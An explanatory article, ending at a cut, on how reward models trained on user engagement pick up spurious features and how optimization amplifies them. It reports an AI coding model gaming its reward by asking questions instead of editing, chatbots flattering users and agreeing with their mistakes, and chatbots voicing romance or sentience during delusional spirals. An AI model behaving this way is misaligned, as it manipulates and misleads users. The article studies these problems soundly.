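# Spurious response features in reward models trained on user engagement

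## How a user's later behaviour becomes a score for one response

A reward model is a program that reads a conversation with a chatbot and scores the chatbot's latest message. Developers use these scores to train the chatbot to write more messages like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones. Most reward models learn from paid annotators who read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. This is slow and expensive, and annotators may like different things from users. Some developers therefore train reward models on engagement labels, which record what users do, such as whether a person keeps talking after a response, taps a heart, asks for another attempt or opens the app again the following week.

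People continue a conversation or return to a chatbot for many reasons, and some traits of a response correlate with those reasons without helping anyone. A reward model trained on engagement can give high scores to responses that end with a question, praise the user or run long, and a chatbot trained on those scores will produce more such responses. A spurious feature is a trait that predicts the label, here engagement, without causing what the developer wants.

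### From a log to a score

The developer of a chatbot that people already use stores each conversation as a sequence of user messages and responses, along with events such as button presses and later visits. A rule then turns an event into a number, usually 1 or 0. For example, the number might be 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if the conversation stopped.

The developer also has to decide which responses get the score. When a user hearts a message, the score goes to that message. A return visit isn't tied to a particular message, so the developer must assign its score to all the earlier responses, assign it to only the last one, or divide it among them in some way.

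This leaves a large set of examples, each made of a conversation so far, one response and a label. The reward model learns to predict the label from the rest. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, built such a model for Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, and wrote its target as

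$$R(r_i) = P(y_i \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the response, $y_i$ its label, $u_{1:i}$ the user's messages up to that point and $r_{1:i-1}$ the earlier responses. Training moves the output towards the share of similar examples labelled 1, so the score estimates how often the event followed responses like this one. The calculation does not distinguish a response that caused the event from one that merely came before it.

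The developer can use the score in two ways. In best-of-N, the chatbot writes several candidate responses and the user sees the one with the highest score, but the chatbot's weights don't change. Reinforcement learning does change the weights of the chatbot, which is called the policy in this setting. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI combines many signals, weighted differently, that cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. An engagement score is usually one of several signals.

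*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, turns user behaviour into rewards for its coding model and ships a new version as often as every five hours. In one round, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The team noticed the drop in editing through its monitoring and changed the reward.

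### One account, forty labels

Dana, an invented user, downloads a chatbot app on a day the developer counts as day 0. That day she works on a cover letter and gets 14 responses, regenerates two of them, and copies the finished letter. On day 1 she asks how to end her lease and gets 17 responses. One gives the wrong notice period, but she doesn't notice. On day 2 she enjoys a chat about her sister's wedding and gets 9 responses. She next opens the app on day 8, because her landlord has rejected her notice.

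The developer's rule gives a 1 to every account that is active at any point from day 8 to day 14. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same window to define retention for Meta's chatbot. Dana qualifies, and the developer takes the simplest option and copies her 1 onto all 40 responses. The reward model now has 40 examples of success, including the small talk, the two attempts that Dana sent back, and the response with the wrong notice period, which is the only one that made her return. If the chatbot had got the notice period right, she might not have returned that week, in which case all 40 responses would have scored 0.

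A return visit carries very little information about any single response. Dana's 40 labels are one observation copied 40 times. If improving one of her responses raised her chance of returning from 30.0% to 30.1%, an experiment that varied only that response would need about 3.3 million accounts in each group to detect the difference (at 5% significance and 80% power), and almost no response occurs twice in real logs. Features of form, such as a closing question, a compliment or a certain length, do recur across millions of accounts. Suppose 30% of responses belong to returning accounts, and 55% of those end with a question, against 50% of the rest. The reward model then predicts returns more accurately if it gives responses with a closing question about 32% and the others about 28%. It will learn that difference whatever the cause, because the pattern is weak but shared by many accounts,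 while the quality of Dana's lease advice is reflected in the data only once.

Developers of recommender systems, which choose the next video or post a person sees, ran into this problem earlier. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe the difficulties they met at the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Outside events affect the return rate, very active users come back whatever the system shows them, and the reward arrives hours or days late, by which time the system in training differs from the one that produced the data. They assigned the time until the next visit to the last request of a session and zero to the others, then trained a second model to estimate from any earlier point how long the user would stay away. In a live test, the gain in day-7 retention over a previously standard method levelled off at 0.063%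 after about 100 days. They call this gain significant at their scale, and it probably is, but it also suggests how little one component of the system can affect a person's decision to return.

Other methods split the credit differently. Liu and Xue (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, treat a user's return as a reward for the whole session and use a probabilistic model to pass that reward back to each recommended item. At Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, mostly avoid the return signal and look for behaviour within a session that predicts it. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked at what came before a jump to three or more active days in each of the next two. About 4% made that jump.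 Clicks on pins, the site's posts, are a plentiful signal, but the direction of their relationship with the jump depended on how the team adjusted them. Clicks predicted the jump when the team ranked a day's clicks against the user's own history, and predicted a lower chance of it when the team adjusted for how many pins the user had seen. Saving a pin predicted the jump in both cases.

Most published chatbot work has not trained on whether users return. Han and colleagues mention a next-day return as a possible label, but warn that retention can be much harder to model than a reaction and leave it for future work. Irvine and colleagues trained on quicker signals and used retention only to judge the outcome of an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to versions of a product. Dana's 40 labels are a very crude way to train on returns.

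### What the common signals measure

The same three days give very different training data depending on the signal that the developer picks.

| Signal | Delay | How much there is | Dana's 40 responses | What it plausibly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another message | Seconds to minutes | A label for every response | 37 ones, 3 zeros | Interest, or confusion, or an unfinished task |
| Retry | Seconds | A label for every response, if no retry counts as approval | 38 ones, 2 zeros | Dissatisfaction with that response |
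| Heart reaction | Seconds to minutes | About 0.1% of messages at Meta | Probably no hearts | Pleasure or gratitude in the moment |
| Copying or sharing | Minutes | Uneven: frequent for factual answers, rare in chat | 1 one, 39 unclear | Use of the text outside the chat |
| Wording of the next message | Seconds to about an hour | Most responses | 37 messages to interpret | Particular errors and unmet requests |
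| Return on day 7 or day 30 | Days to weeks | One fact per account | 40 identical labels | Need, habit, general satisfaction |

Signals that arrive quickly and apply to a single response tend to be either rare or ambiguous. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that users rarely rate chatbot responses. Chai got round this by asking users for a star rating on 5% of responses. Follow-up messages are plentiful, but their meaning depends almost entirely on their content. A follow-up can reveal that the answer was wrong, ignored an instruction or missed the user's preferences (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026), but a label that only records whether a follow-up arrived counts each of these as a success.

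Missing signals are a separate problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write an observed action, such as copying a response, as a product:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

$Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the response, and $T$ is 1 if the user is in a position to act on that. $Y$ is 1 only when both are. A zero can mean that the user disliked the response, or that she liked it and had no reason to copy anything. Dana enjoyed talking about the wedding and copied none of it. A reward model that treats her 9 uncopied responses as failures will learn that small talk is bad, when in fact people seldom paste it into a document.

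It is also ambiguous when a user doesn't return. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful enough to return to. The same post says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Both can be true, so a user who stops returning may have nothing left to ask.

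Behaviour can still be useful evidence. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and eye gaze of 59 paid workers while they read responses to 1,336 questions. A reward model that used these traces predicted preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for a model that used only the text. But the study was small and its participants were paid, and gaze, unlike a return visit a week later, is tied to a particular passage.

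A related worry is that a log contains only one response per conversation, whereas annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, which holds everything else equal. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, discarded one response from each pair at random, and trained on the rest with 1 and 0 labels. Accuracy at ranking responses fell by only about 3%, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. I find this encouraging for training on thumbs and hearts. It is less relevant to returns, because every label in that dataset came from a person judging that specific response.

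### When a feature is spurious

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on the goal. Let $f$ be something that a response has or lacks, $L$ the engagement label and $G$ the outcome that the developer wants. The feature is spurious relative to $G$ when both of these hold:

$$P(L=1 \mid f=1) > P(L=1 \mid f=0)$$

$$E[G \mid do(f=1)] \le E[G \mid do(f=0)]$$

The first line describes the logs, where responses with the feature are labelled 1 more often. The second describes an experiment. The $do$ means that somebody adds or removes the feature and changes nothing else in the response. If adding it does not improve $G$ on average, the association in the logs did not indicate what the developer wanted. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use much the same idea in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards. They describe feature-level exploitation,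 where a policy amplifies surface traits that are associated with high scores but have no causal link to success at the task. Their examples include excessive length and sycophancy, which is agreement or praise beyond what the facts support.

Suppose that one of Dana's lease responses ends, "Would you like me to draft the letter?" Three things could be true of that question.

- It does not cause engagement. People with lease trouble come back because lease trouble drags on, and they would come back just as often without the question. The feature is then spurious even for a company that cares only about return visits.
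- It causes engagement but no benefit. Dana says yes because saying yes is easy, and gets a letter that she had already written. For a company whose goal is engagement the question works and is not spurious. For one whose goal is to help Dana, it is.
- It causes both. Dana did not know that notice had to be in writing, and the offer gets her a letter she needs. The feature is not spurious under either goal, and a developer who strips it out makes the product worse.

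A response can also help without causing any engagement, by settling the matter so well that the user leaves. Such a response gets no credit in the label, though nothing about it is spurious.

The usual candidates for spurious features are closing questions, flattery, emotional appeals, length and warmth. A closing question is a question or an offer of further help at the end of a response. Flattery, a form of sycophancy, is praise that the user's work or idea has not earned. An emotional appeal uses the user's feelings to keep them in the conversation, as when a companion chatbot answers a goodbye by sounding hurt. Warmth is a friendly, caring tone. A policy can easily add any of these features to nearly any response without knowing more about leases. Most of them can also be part of real help, since some questions need long answers and a frightened person may need a kind one. In all three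 cases, Dana's log would contain a response ending in a question, with a 1 beside it.

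## Confounding: why warm responses and returning users go together

Chatbot responses depend on what users write, so they aren't randomly assigned. Someone who writes about a lonely evening gets a gentler answer than someone who pastes in a broken spreadsheet formula, and may also be more likely to open the app the next day. Warm responses and return visits are then correlated in the logs, even if warmth has no effect on whether users return. The kind of user is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the response and the outcome.

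A causal graph expresses this with arrows that stand for "affects":

$$\text{warm response} \leftarrow \text{prompt} \leftarrow \text{kind of user} \rightarrow \text{return visit}$$

In this causal model, a warm response does not affect whether the user returns, so rewriting a response to be warmer would not change the return rate. The two still correlate because the users who tend to receive warm responses are also more likely to return.

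### A feature that does nothing but predicts returns

Suppose an app has 1,000 users and each receives one response. Of these users, 300 want company, and 60% of them return. The other 700 bring tasks, and 30% of them return. Warm responses go to 80% of the users who want company and 20% of the users with tasks. Warmth has no effect on whether users in either group return.

| | Sent to company seekers | Sent to task users | Total | Followed by a return |
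|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm responses | 240 (144 returns) | 140 (42 returns) | 380 | 186, or 48.9% |
| Other responses | 60 (36 returns) | 560 (168 returns) | 620 | 204, or 32.9% |

The 16-point gap comes entirely from who received what. Company seekers got 63% of the warm responses and only 10% of the others. Within each group the return rate is the same with or without warmth. An experiment that gave everyone a warm response would find a return rate of

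$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 39\%$$

and an experiment that gave nobody one would also find 39%.

Confounding can even make a harmful effect look beneficial. If a warm response lowered the chance of returning by 5 percentage points in both groups, users would still return after 43.9% of the warm responses and 32.9% of the others. A developer who looked only at the logs would conclude that warmth improves retention.

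### Why reading the prompt does not remove the gap

In theory, a reward model that sees the conversation should avoid this error. If the chatbot wrote its response from the conversation alone, and the reward model has the same text, then differences between possible responses to that text are random. The kind of user can influence the response only through the text, so it doesn't bias the comparison. With enough examples of the same conversation, the reward model would learn that warmth has no effect on whether users return.

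In practice, conversations and responses almost never recur, so the reward model has to generalize from similar ones, and it infers the user's purpose imperfectly. Suppose it estimates from the prompt a 90% probability that a user came for company. A warm response raises that estimate to 97%, and a plain one lowers it to 69%. The predicted return rates are then 59.2% and 50.8%, so about half of the original gap remains even when the prompt gives a fairly good estimate. The gap would disappear only if the model could identify the user's purpose with certainty.

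The chatbot may also have information that the reward model lacks, such as memories of earlier chats or a user's settings. If users seeking company almost always get warm responses, the data contain few plain responses to these users for comparison. When the developer later uses the reward model to choose between two drafts for one user, the choice doesn't change who she is, so the extra points for the warm draft don't reflect a higher chance that she will return.

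### Users choose how the chatbot talks

Users often pick the style themselves. On a companion app they choose a character, and on a general chatbot they may write instructions about tone or switch to voice. People who want closeness tend to choose warmer styles, so a difference in return rates between styles partly reflects who chose them.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compares people who chose between voice and text with people assigned to one at random. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a language model to detect emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support, in 398,707 ChatGPT conversations. Most of these cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The team then ran a 28-day trial that randomly assigned people to text or to one of two voice personalities, and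 found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. They infer that people who want emotional engagement choose voice.

This is good evidence that users' choice of mode can produce a large gap in logs. But the trial may understate the effect of voice on people who want to use it, because participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day, many on set topics, and nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Emotional cues are also a different measure from return visits.

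Not every setting sorts people this way. Phang and colleagues found about the same rates of emotional cues among users with and without Custom Instructions, a feature that lets users describe how they want ChatGPT to respond. Custom Instructions could still sort users by other traits, such as a preference for short answers.

### Heavy users supply more of the data

Each response is one row of training data, so people who send more messages count for more. Suppose the company seekers in the example send three times as many messages as the task users. Then about 47% of rows belong to people who return, although only 39% of people return.

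Heavy use can also change which feature looks good, even without confounding. Suppose warmth raises the return rate by 5 points among company seekers and lowers it by 5 points among task users. Warmth then lowers the return rate by 2 points when averaged over users, but raises it by 0.6 points when averaged over rows, because company seekers supply 56% of the rows. A reward model trained on rows would therefore favour warmth in an app where it makes most users less likely to return. Counting each person once avoids this. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did so in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, using one session per user to compare behaviour under two versions of Ash, a mental health chatbot.

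Emotional use seems concentrated in a small share of users. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, Phang and colleagues found that most people almost never triggered a given detector of emotional use. In the top tenth of users, detectors fired regularly, and for a few people they fired in more than half of conversations. A reward model trained on that group's data would learn a lot about a small number of people.

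In the trial, people who socialized less at the start used ChatGPT more, but the correlation was only −0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation in use, so heavy users can't simply be described as lonely people looking for company. The full report of the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), describes a second route to heavy use. It links high usage combined with non-personal conversations to emotional dependence and problematic use, even though such conversations tend to contain little emotion. A reward model could therefore give undeserved credit to different features in different products. If an app's most loyal users are programmers, for example, the model could learn to favour code blocks.

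Heavy users seem to stay heavy users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of companion chatbots twice, and among the 439 who answered both times, engagement in the first survey predicted engagement in the second. The paper interprets this as engagement reinforcing itself, but stable differences between people would produce the same pattern.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much people can differ in engagement. Participants answered questions with a chatbot available. In one model of whether they engaged at all, the variance between people was 22.87 and the variance between questions was 0.01. If the model uses the usual log-odds scale, a person one standard deviation above average had about 119 times the odds of engaging, while a question one standard deviation above average raised the odds by a factor of about 1.1. The first figure is probably too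 high, because many participants never engaged, which can inflate such estimates. But a correction seems unlikely to reverse the ordering.

### People who left early are missing

Logs contain little about people who tried a chatbot once and disliked it. Developers lose even that data if they train only on accounts with enough activity, which is a natural way to clean the data.

Suppose 1,000 new task users start a first session, and half get warm responses while the other half get plain ones. In each half, 100 people are barely interested and 400 are keen. With plain responses, 10 of the barely interested people and 140 of the keen ones return, a return rate of 30%. With warm responses, the barely interested people find the tone irritating and leave after two messages, while the keen ones return as before, so the rate is 28%. If the developer then drops accounts with fewer than three messages,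 the warm group shrinks to 400 people, of whom 140 return, while the plain group keeps all 500. In the filtered training data, the return rate is 35% for warm responses and 30% for plain ones, even though warm responses slightly reduced returns.

Experiments can have the same problem when people drop out. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for their trial and analysed the 981 who finished. If people who disliked their assigned version quit more often, the finishers would make that version look better than it was. The nine groups averaged 109 finishers and none had fewer than 99, so large differences in dropout seem unlikely. This check isn't possible with ordinary logs, because users weren't assigned to versions.

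*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports a related pattern in the logs of Asta, an AI tool for scientific research. First-time users who gave a thumbs up were likely to return, while those who took no action were the least likely to. The thumbs up may reflect a good answer, but it may also come from a researcher who had already decided to adopt the tool and was trying out its buttons. According to the paper, novelty probably affects what first-time users do.

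### Contented users elicit cheerful responses

The user's mood can also influence the response. A user types, "That worked, thank you so much!" and the chatbot replies that it is delighted to have helped. The user is satisfied and comes back next week. A reward model trained on return visits will learn that expressions of delight predict them very well, even though an earlier, perhaps dry response solved the problem.

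Chatbots mirror users strongly in emotional conversations too. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as average to express it within the next three messages. The average covers every user in the study, so part of that figure reflects differences between people. Still, users' own words clearly helped set the tone of the replies they received.

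The meaning of users' praise depends on who gives it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback in the wording of users' messages in two public collections of chats. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, while LMSYS users compared anonymous models on a website, often with trick questions. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average, perhaps because users had set a clear, difficult task and got a good answer. In LMSYS, they were of the lowest quality, and many came from people who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and praised it to encourage it. A reward model trained on praise would learn to favour quite different responses depending on which collection it was trained on.

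### The stage of a conversation

The first response in a conversation is often businesslike, but by the fortieth the two sides may have a shared joke. A user who reaches the fortieth response has also already chosen to continue 39 times. If the label records whether the user sends another message, the reward model will attribute the user's persistence to features that are common late in conversations.

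Confounding can also bias a reward model against a style. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants became less likely to use the chatbot as the session went on, perhaps because they were tired. In the LMSYS chats that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, 43 of 74 second messages from users contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. Praise was rare and later messages often contained complaints, so a reward model trained on such feedback could penalize a style just because it tends to appear late in a conversation.

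### Romantic talk and long conversations in the logs of delusional spirals

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow with a chatbot's encouragement. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, some through an online survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organization. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. The team defined 28 kinds of content, such as romantic interest, claims that the chatbot is sentient, and suicidal thoughts, and used a language model to identify them in each message.

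They then asked whether each kind of content went with longer conversations. For each kind they fitted the regression

$$\log(\text{messages remaining}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{content present} + \beta_2 \cdot f + \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the conversation already completed. The idea is to compare messages at the same relative position. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims of sentience by the chatbot and statements that the user's ideas had grand significance also went with longer conversations.

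The control for relative position limits what this result can show. Let $L$ be the total length of a conversation and $t$ the position of the message, so that $f = t/L$. The number of messages remaining is $L - t$, which equals $L(1-f)$, and so

$$\log(\text{messages remaining}) = \log L + \log(1-f)$$

For a fixed $f$, the number of messages remaining depends only on $L$. The regression in effect compares the total lengths of conversations that contain romantic messages with those of conversations that don't. It says almost nothing about what happened after the romantic message in particular. (The match isn't exact, because the regression adjusts for $f$ with a straight line instead of $\log(1-f)$.)

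Suppose every conversation turns romantic at message 100, and this has no effect on when people stop. Halfway through, a 50-message conversation has 25 messages left and no romance, while a 1,000-message conversation has 500 left and is already romantic. Someone comparing the two could conclude that romantic talk makes conversations 20 times as long, when the long one became romantic only because it lasted past message 100.

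A better comparison would take two conversations that have both reached message 100, one romantic and one not, and count the messages that follow. That would still leave differences between people, which are large in this data. Among participants with at least 50 conversations, median conversation length ranged from 6 messages for one person to 196 for another. One participant supplied 31% of all messages, and two supplied 48%. The regression has no term for the individual. Its margin of error accounts for repeated messages from the same person, but the estimate itself still includes differences between people. If the participants who enjoy romantic talk are also the ones who write for hours, the same result would appear even if the chatbot's words had no effect.

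The sample is also limited, because every participant had reported harm and the team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study has no comparison group of people who had romantic conversations and stopped when they liked, or of people who left early. Labeling errors are probably a smaller problem. In a check of 20 messages, the language model and the human majority disagreed only once about whether the chatbot had expressed romantic interest.

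Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such topics could either promote heavy use or result from it, and they call for causal studies, though elsewhere they describe the chatbot's behaviour as tactics that may lead to excessive use. They may well be right, since a chatbot that declares its love could plausibly keep a lonely person talking. The severity of these cases is a good reason to test this, and randomized tests of warmth and emotional appeals would give better evidence than these logs. The association alone would be enough to mislead a reward model, though, because one trained on the logs to predict conversation length would score declarations of love highly whichever explanation is true.

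### How much a follow-up or a correlation reveals

Many signals in chat logs have little to do with the preceding response. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that about 82% gave no explicit feedback. Of those, 86% (roughly 70% of all follow-ups) were new requests unrelated to the previous response. About 17% of the messages were negative, and some of that criticism was undeserved, such as complaints about correct refusals.

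Liu and colleagues reached a very different figure for the same collection. In the 34 WildChat conversations they labelled by hand, feedback appeared in 30 of 34 second messages and in 85 of 86 from the fifth onwards. Their definition of negative feedback includes rephrasing a request or asking for more detail, and their sample was small, which may explain much of the difference. Automatic labelling adds further error, as GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback the team had marked by hand. Liu and colleagues also report that training a model to imitate responses that drew praise and avoid those that drew complaints can make the model worse.

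More data doesn't remove this noise if it differs between kinds of response. Wang and colleagues' model of copying separates liking a response from being in a position to act on it. They point out that some responses are more likely than others to prompt any action at all, and argue that existing statistical corrections fail when this problem occurs together with a lack of clear negative examples.

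The experiments on Ash suggest that correlation with return visits can be a poor guide for choosing responses. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours after each response, including return visits, and used it to choose among candidate responses. Choosing by predicted return alone made little difference, because the predictions hardly varied between candidates. We would expect this if returning depends mainly on the user.

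The team also tried weighting 17 behaviours by how strongly each correlated with return in their measurements. In simulated conversations, this raised predicted retention by 1.41 percentage points, compared with 1.47 points from rewarding only the user's agreement with the chatbot. The difference is tiny, and the predictions come from a second model, which the team trusts to rank options but not to measure their effects. Still, the weighting did no better than rewarding agreement alone.

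## How optimization makes a slightly favoured feature common

A reward model can be wrong about a feature and still predict well. In Dana's app, the model predicted that users would return after about 32% of responses with a closing question and 28% of the others. That difference explains only about 0.2% of the variation in the labels, so the model's accuracy on new logs would be almost the same without it.

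A bonus for ending with a question matters much more when the developer uses the scores to select responses or train a model than when the scores only predict engagement with existing responses, because optimization favours responses that score highly. The reward model scores some answers about leases too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel out across conversations. The bonus for ending with a question favours the same change in every conversation.

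### The exponential weight

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how far such a bonus shifts a policy. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from a standard training objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

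Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ its reward score and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the base policy, meaning the policy before this round of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and it is 0 when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure, because a larger $\beta$ makes the penalty smaller. The exact solution is

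$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's base probability by the weight $e^{\beta r}$, then divides by $Z$, the average weight under the base policy, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this policy.

Now let $g$ be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Theorem 1 of the paper gives the change in how often the behaviour appears:

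$$E_{\pi_\beta}[g] - E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weights among the base policy's responses to the prompt. The formula does not depend on why responses score highly. When $\beta$ is small, the change is approximately $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$, so its direction depends only on whether responses with the behaviour score higher on average than those without it.

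### A teaser ending, from 10% to 69%

Suppose that 10% of the base policy's responses close with a teaser, such as "There's one clause landlords hope you'll miss. Want to hear it?" The reward model adds a bonus $\delta$ to these responses, and their scores are otherwise just like the rest. After optimization, the share of responses with a teaser ending is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{\beta\delta}}{0.1\,e^{\beta\delta} + 0.9}$$

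The feature's share of responses is 23% when $\beta\delta = 1$, 45% when it is 2 and 69% when it is 3. The share $s$ grows at a rate of $s(1-s)$ per unit of $\beta\delta$, so it grows slowly at first and fastest when half of all responses have the feature.

Training in smaller steps does not by itself limit the increase in teaser endings. If a developer runs two rounds at $\beta\delta = 1$ with the same reward model, using the policy from the first as the base policy for the second, teaser endings reach 45%, the same as in one round at $\beta\delta = 2$.

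### Choosing the best of several drafts

Best-of-N has a parallel formula. Let $U$ be the fraction of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. That response beats $N-1$ other drafts with probability $U^{N-1}$, and Theorem 3 states that

$$E_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

With $N = 16$, a response at the 90th percentile beats the other 15 drafts about 21% of the time, while a median response does so about once in 33,000 attempts. Selection therefore depends almost entirely on which responses rank highest. Unlike the exponential formula, this one describes the procedure exactly if no two drafts tie.

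If the teaser bonus is large enough to decide every ranking, the winning draft contains a teaser whenever at least one of the $N$ drafts does, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^N$. A smaller bonus can be outweighed by other differences between drafts. The last two rows of the table assume that these differences follow a bell curve and that the bonus equals half a standard deviation.

| Optimization | Responses with a teaser ending |
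|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Exponential weight, $\beta\delta = 1$ | 23% |
| Exponential weight, $\beta\delta = 2$ | 45% |
| Exponential weight, $\beta\delta = 3$ | 69% |
| Best-of-4, bonus always decides | 34% |
| Best-of-16, bonus always decides | 81% |
| Best-of-4, bonus of half a standard deviation | 15% |
| Best-of-16, bonus of half a standard deviation | 20% |

The effect of a bonus depends on its size relative to the other differences between drafts. In the experiments on Ash, predicted return hardly varied between candidate responses. With a reward model like that, even a tiny bonus for a recurring feature could determine many of the rankings.

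### Where amplification is weak, and where it reverses

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula in Theorem 1 becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the share of base responses with the behaviour, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of responses with and without it. The product $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base policy almost never or almost always shows the behaviour, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification then effectively disappears. For example, a policy that almost never accepts a particular false claim gives the optimizer almost no agreeing responses to favour.

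A feature that is rare in base responses can still become common if the bonus is large. If only 0.1% of base responses have a teaser ending, the share rises to 0.7% at $\beta\delta = 2$, which few people would notice, and to 75% at $\beta\delta = 8$. Enough optimization pressure can make any favoured behaviour common unless the base model never produces it.

The direction of the change can also flip as $\beta$ grows, because the exponential weight increasingly favours the few highest scores. Suppose that every response without a teaser scores 1. Of the responses with one, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, perhaps because a few teasers closely resemble messages that drew many replies. Teasers score worse on average, and at $\beta = 0.5$ their share falls from 10% to 7%. At $\beta = 1$ it is 9%, and at $\beta = 2$ it is 77%. The paper's appendix gives an example of the opposite, in which a behaviour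 spreads under weak optimization but disappears under strong optimization. In both cases, a pilot that used weak optimization would mislead the developer about the effect of strong optimization.

### Tests on agreement with users' mistakes

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, using factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. In others, the user challenges the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

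The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30–40% of them the agreeing responses scored higher on average. This fraction was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones did no better. The team warns that the two sets of instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their content. They did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may be a preference for an encouraging tone.

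They then divided the prompts by which kind of response scored higher, and applied best-of-N to a different policy with no special instructions. As $N$ grew, the selected responses agreed with the mistake more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often where correction had. The method partly guarantees this result, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. But the two steps used responses from different language models, so the test is still evidence that a score gap measured on responses written to instructions predicts how selection will change ordinary ones. They also found that a policy trained with reinforcement learning agreed with mistakes more often than the policy it started from. That comparison covers a single pair of models and can't isolate the cause.

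### What carries over to engagement labels

All three reward models learned from preference comparisons, not engagement. The theorems take the score as given, so they also apply to reward models trained on engagement, where the score could be the probability that the user sends another message. A developer can calculate the shift in the same way from how often the base policy uses a feature and how the reward model scores responses with and without it.

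Shapira and colleagues trace the bias toward agreement to annotators who compare an agreeing response with a correcting one. They convert the annotators' preferences on such pairs to log-odds and average them. If the average is positive, and the preferences fit the form the reward model assumes, the model scores agreement higher. (Agreement can win most comparisons and still score lower on average if it loses a few overwhelmingly.) This explanation does not carry over to engagement logs, which usually lack such pairs. There, a bonus for warmth or closing questions can arise from confounding alone.

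Shapira and colleagues suspect that annotators who rate responses to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. Chatbot users always react to responses to their own prompts, so the conjecture might extend to reward models trained on hearts and thumbs. The paper does not test the conjecture, but it derives a penalty on agreement that would cancel the predicted increase in sycophancy.

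### Overoptimization, from 2022 to 2026

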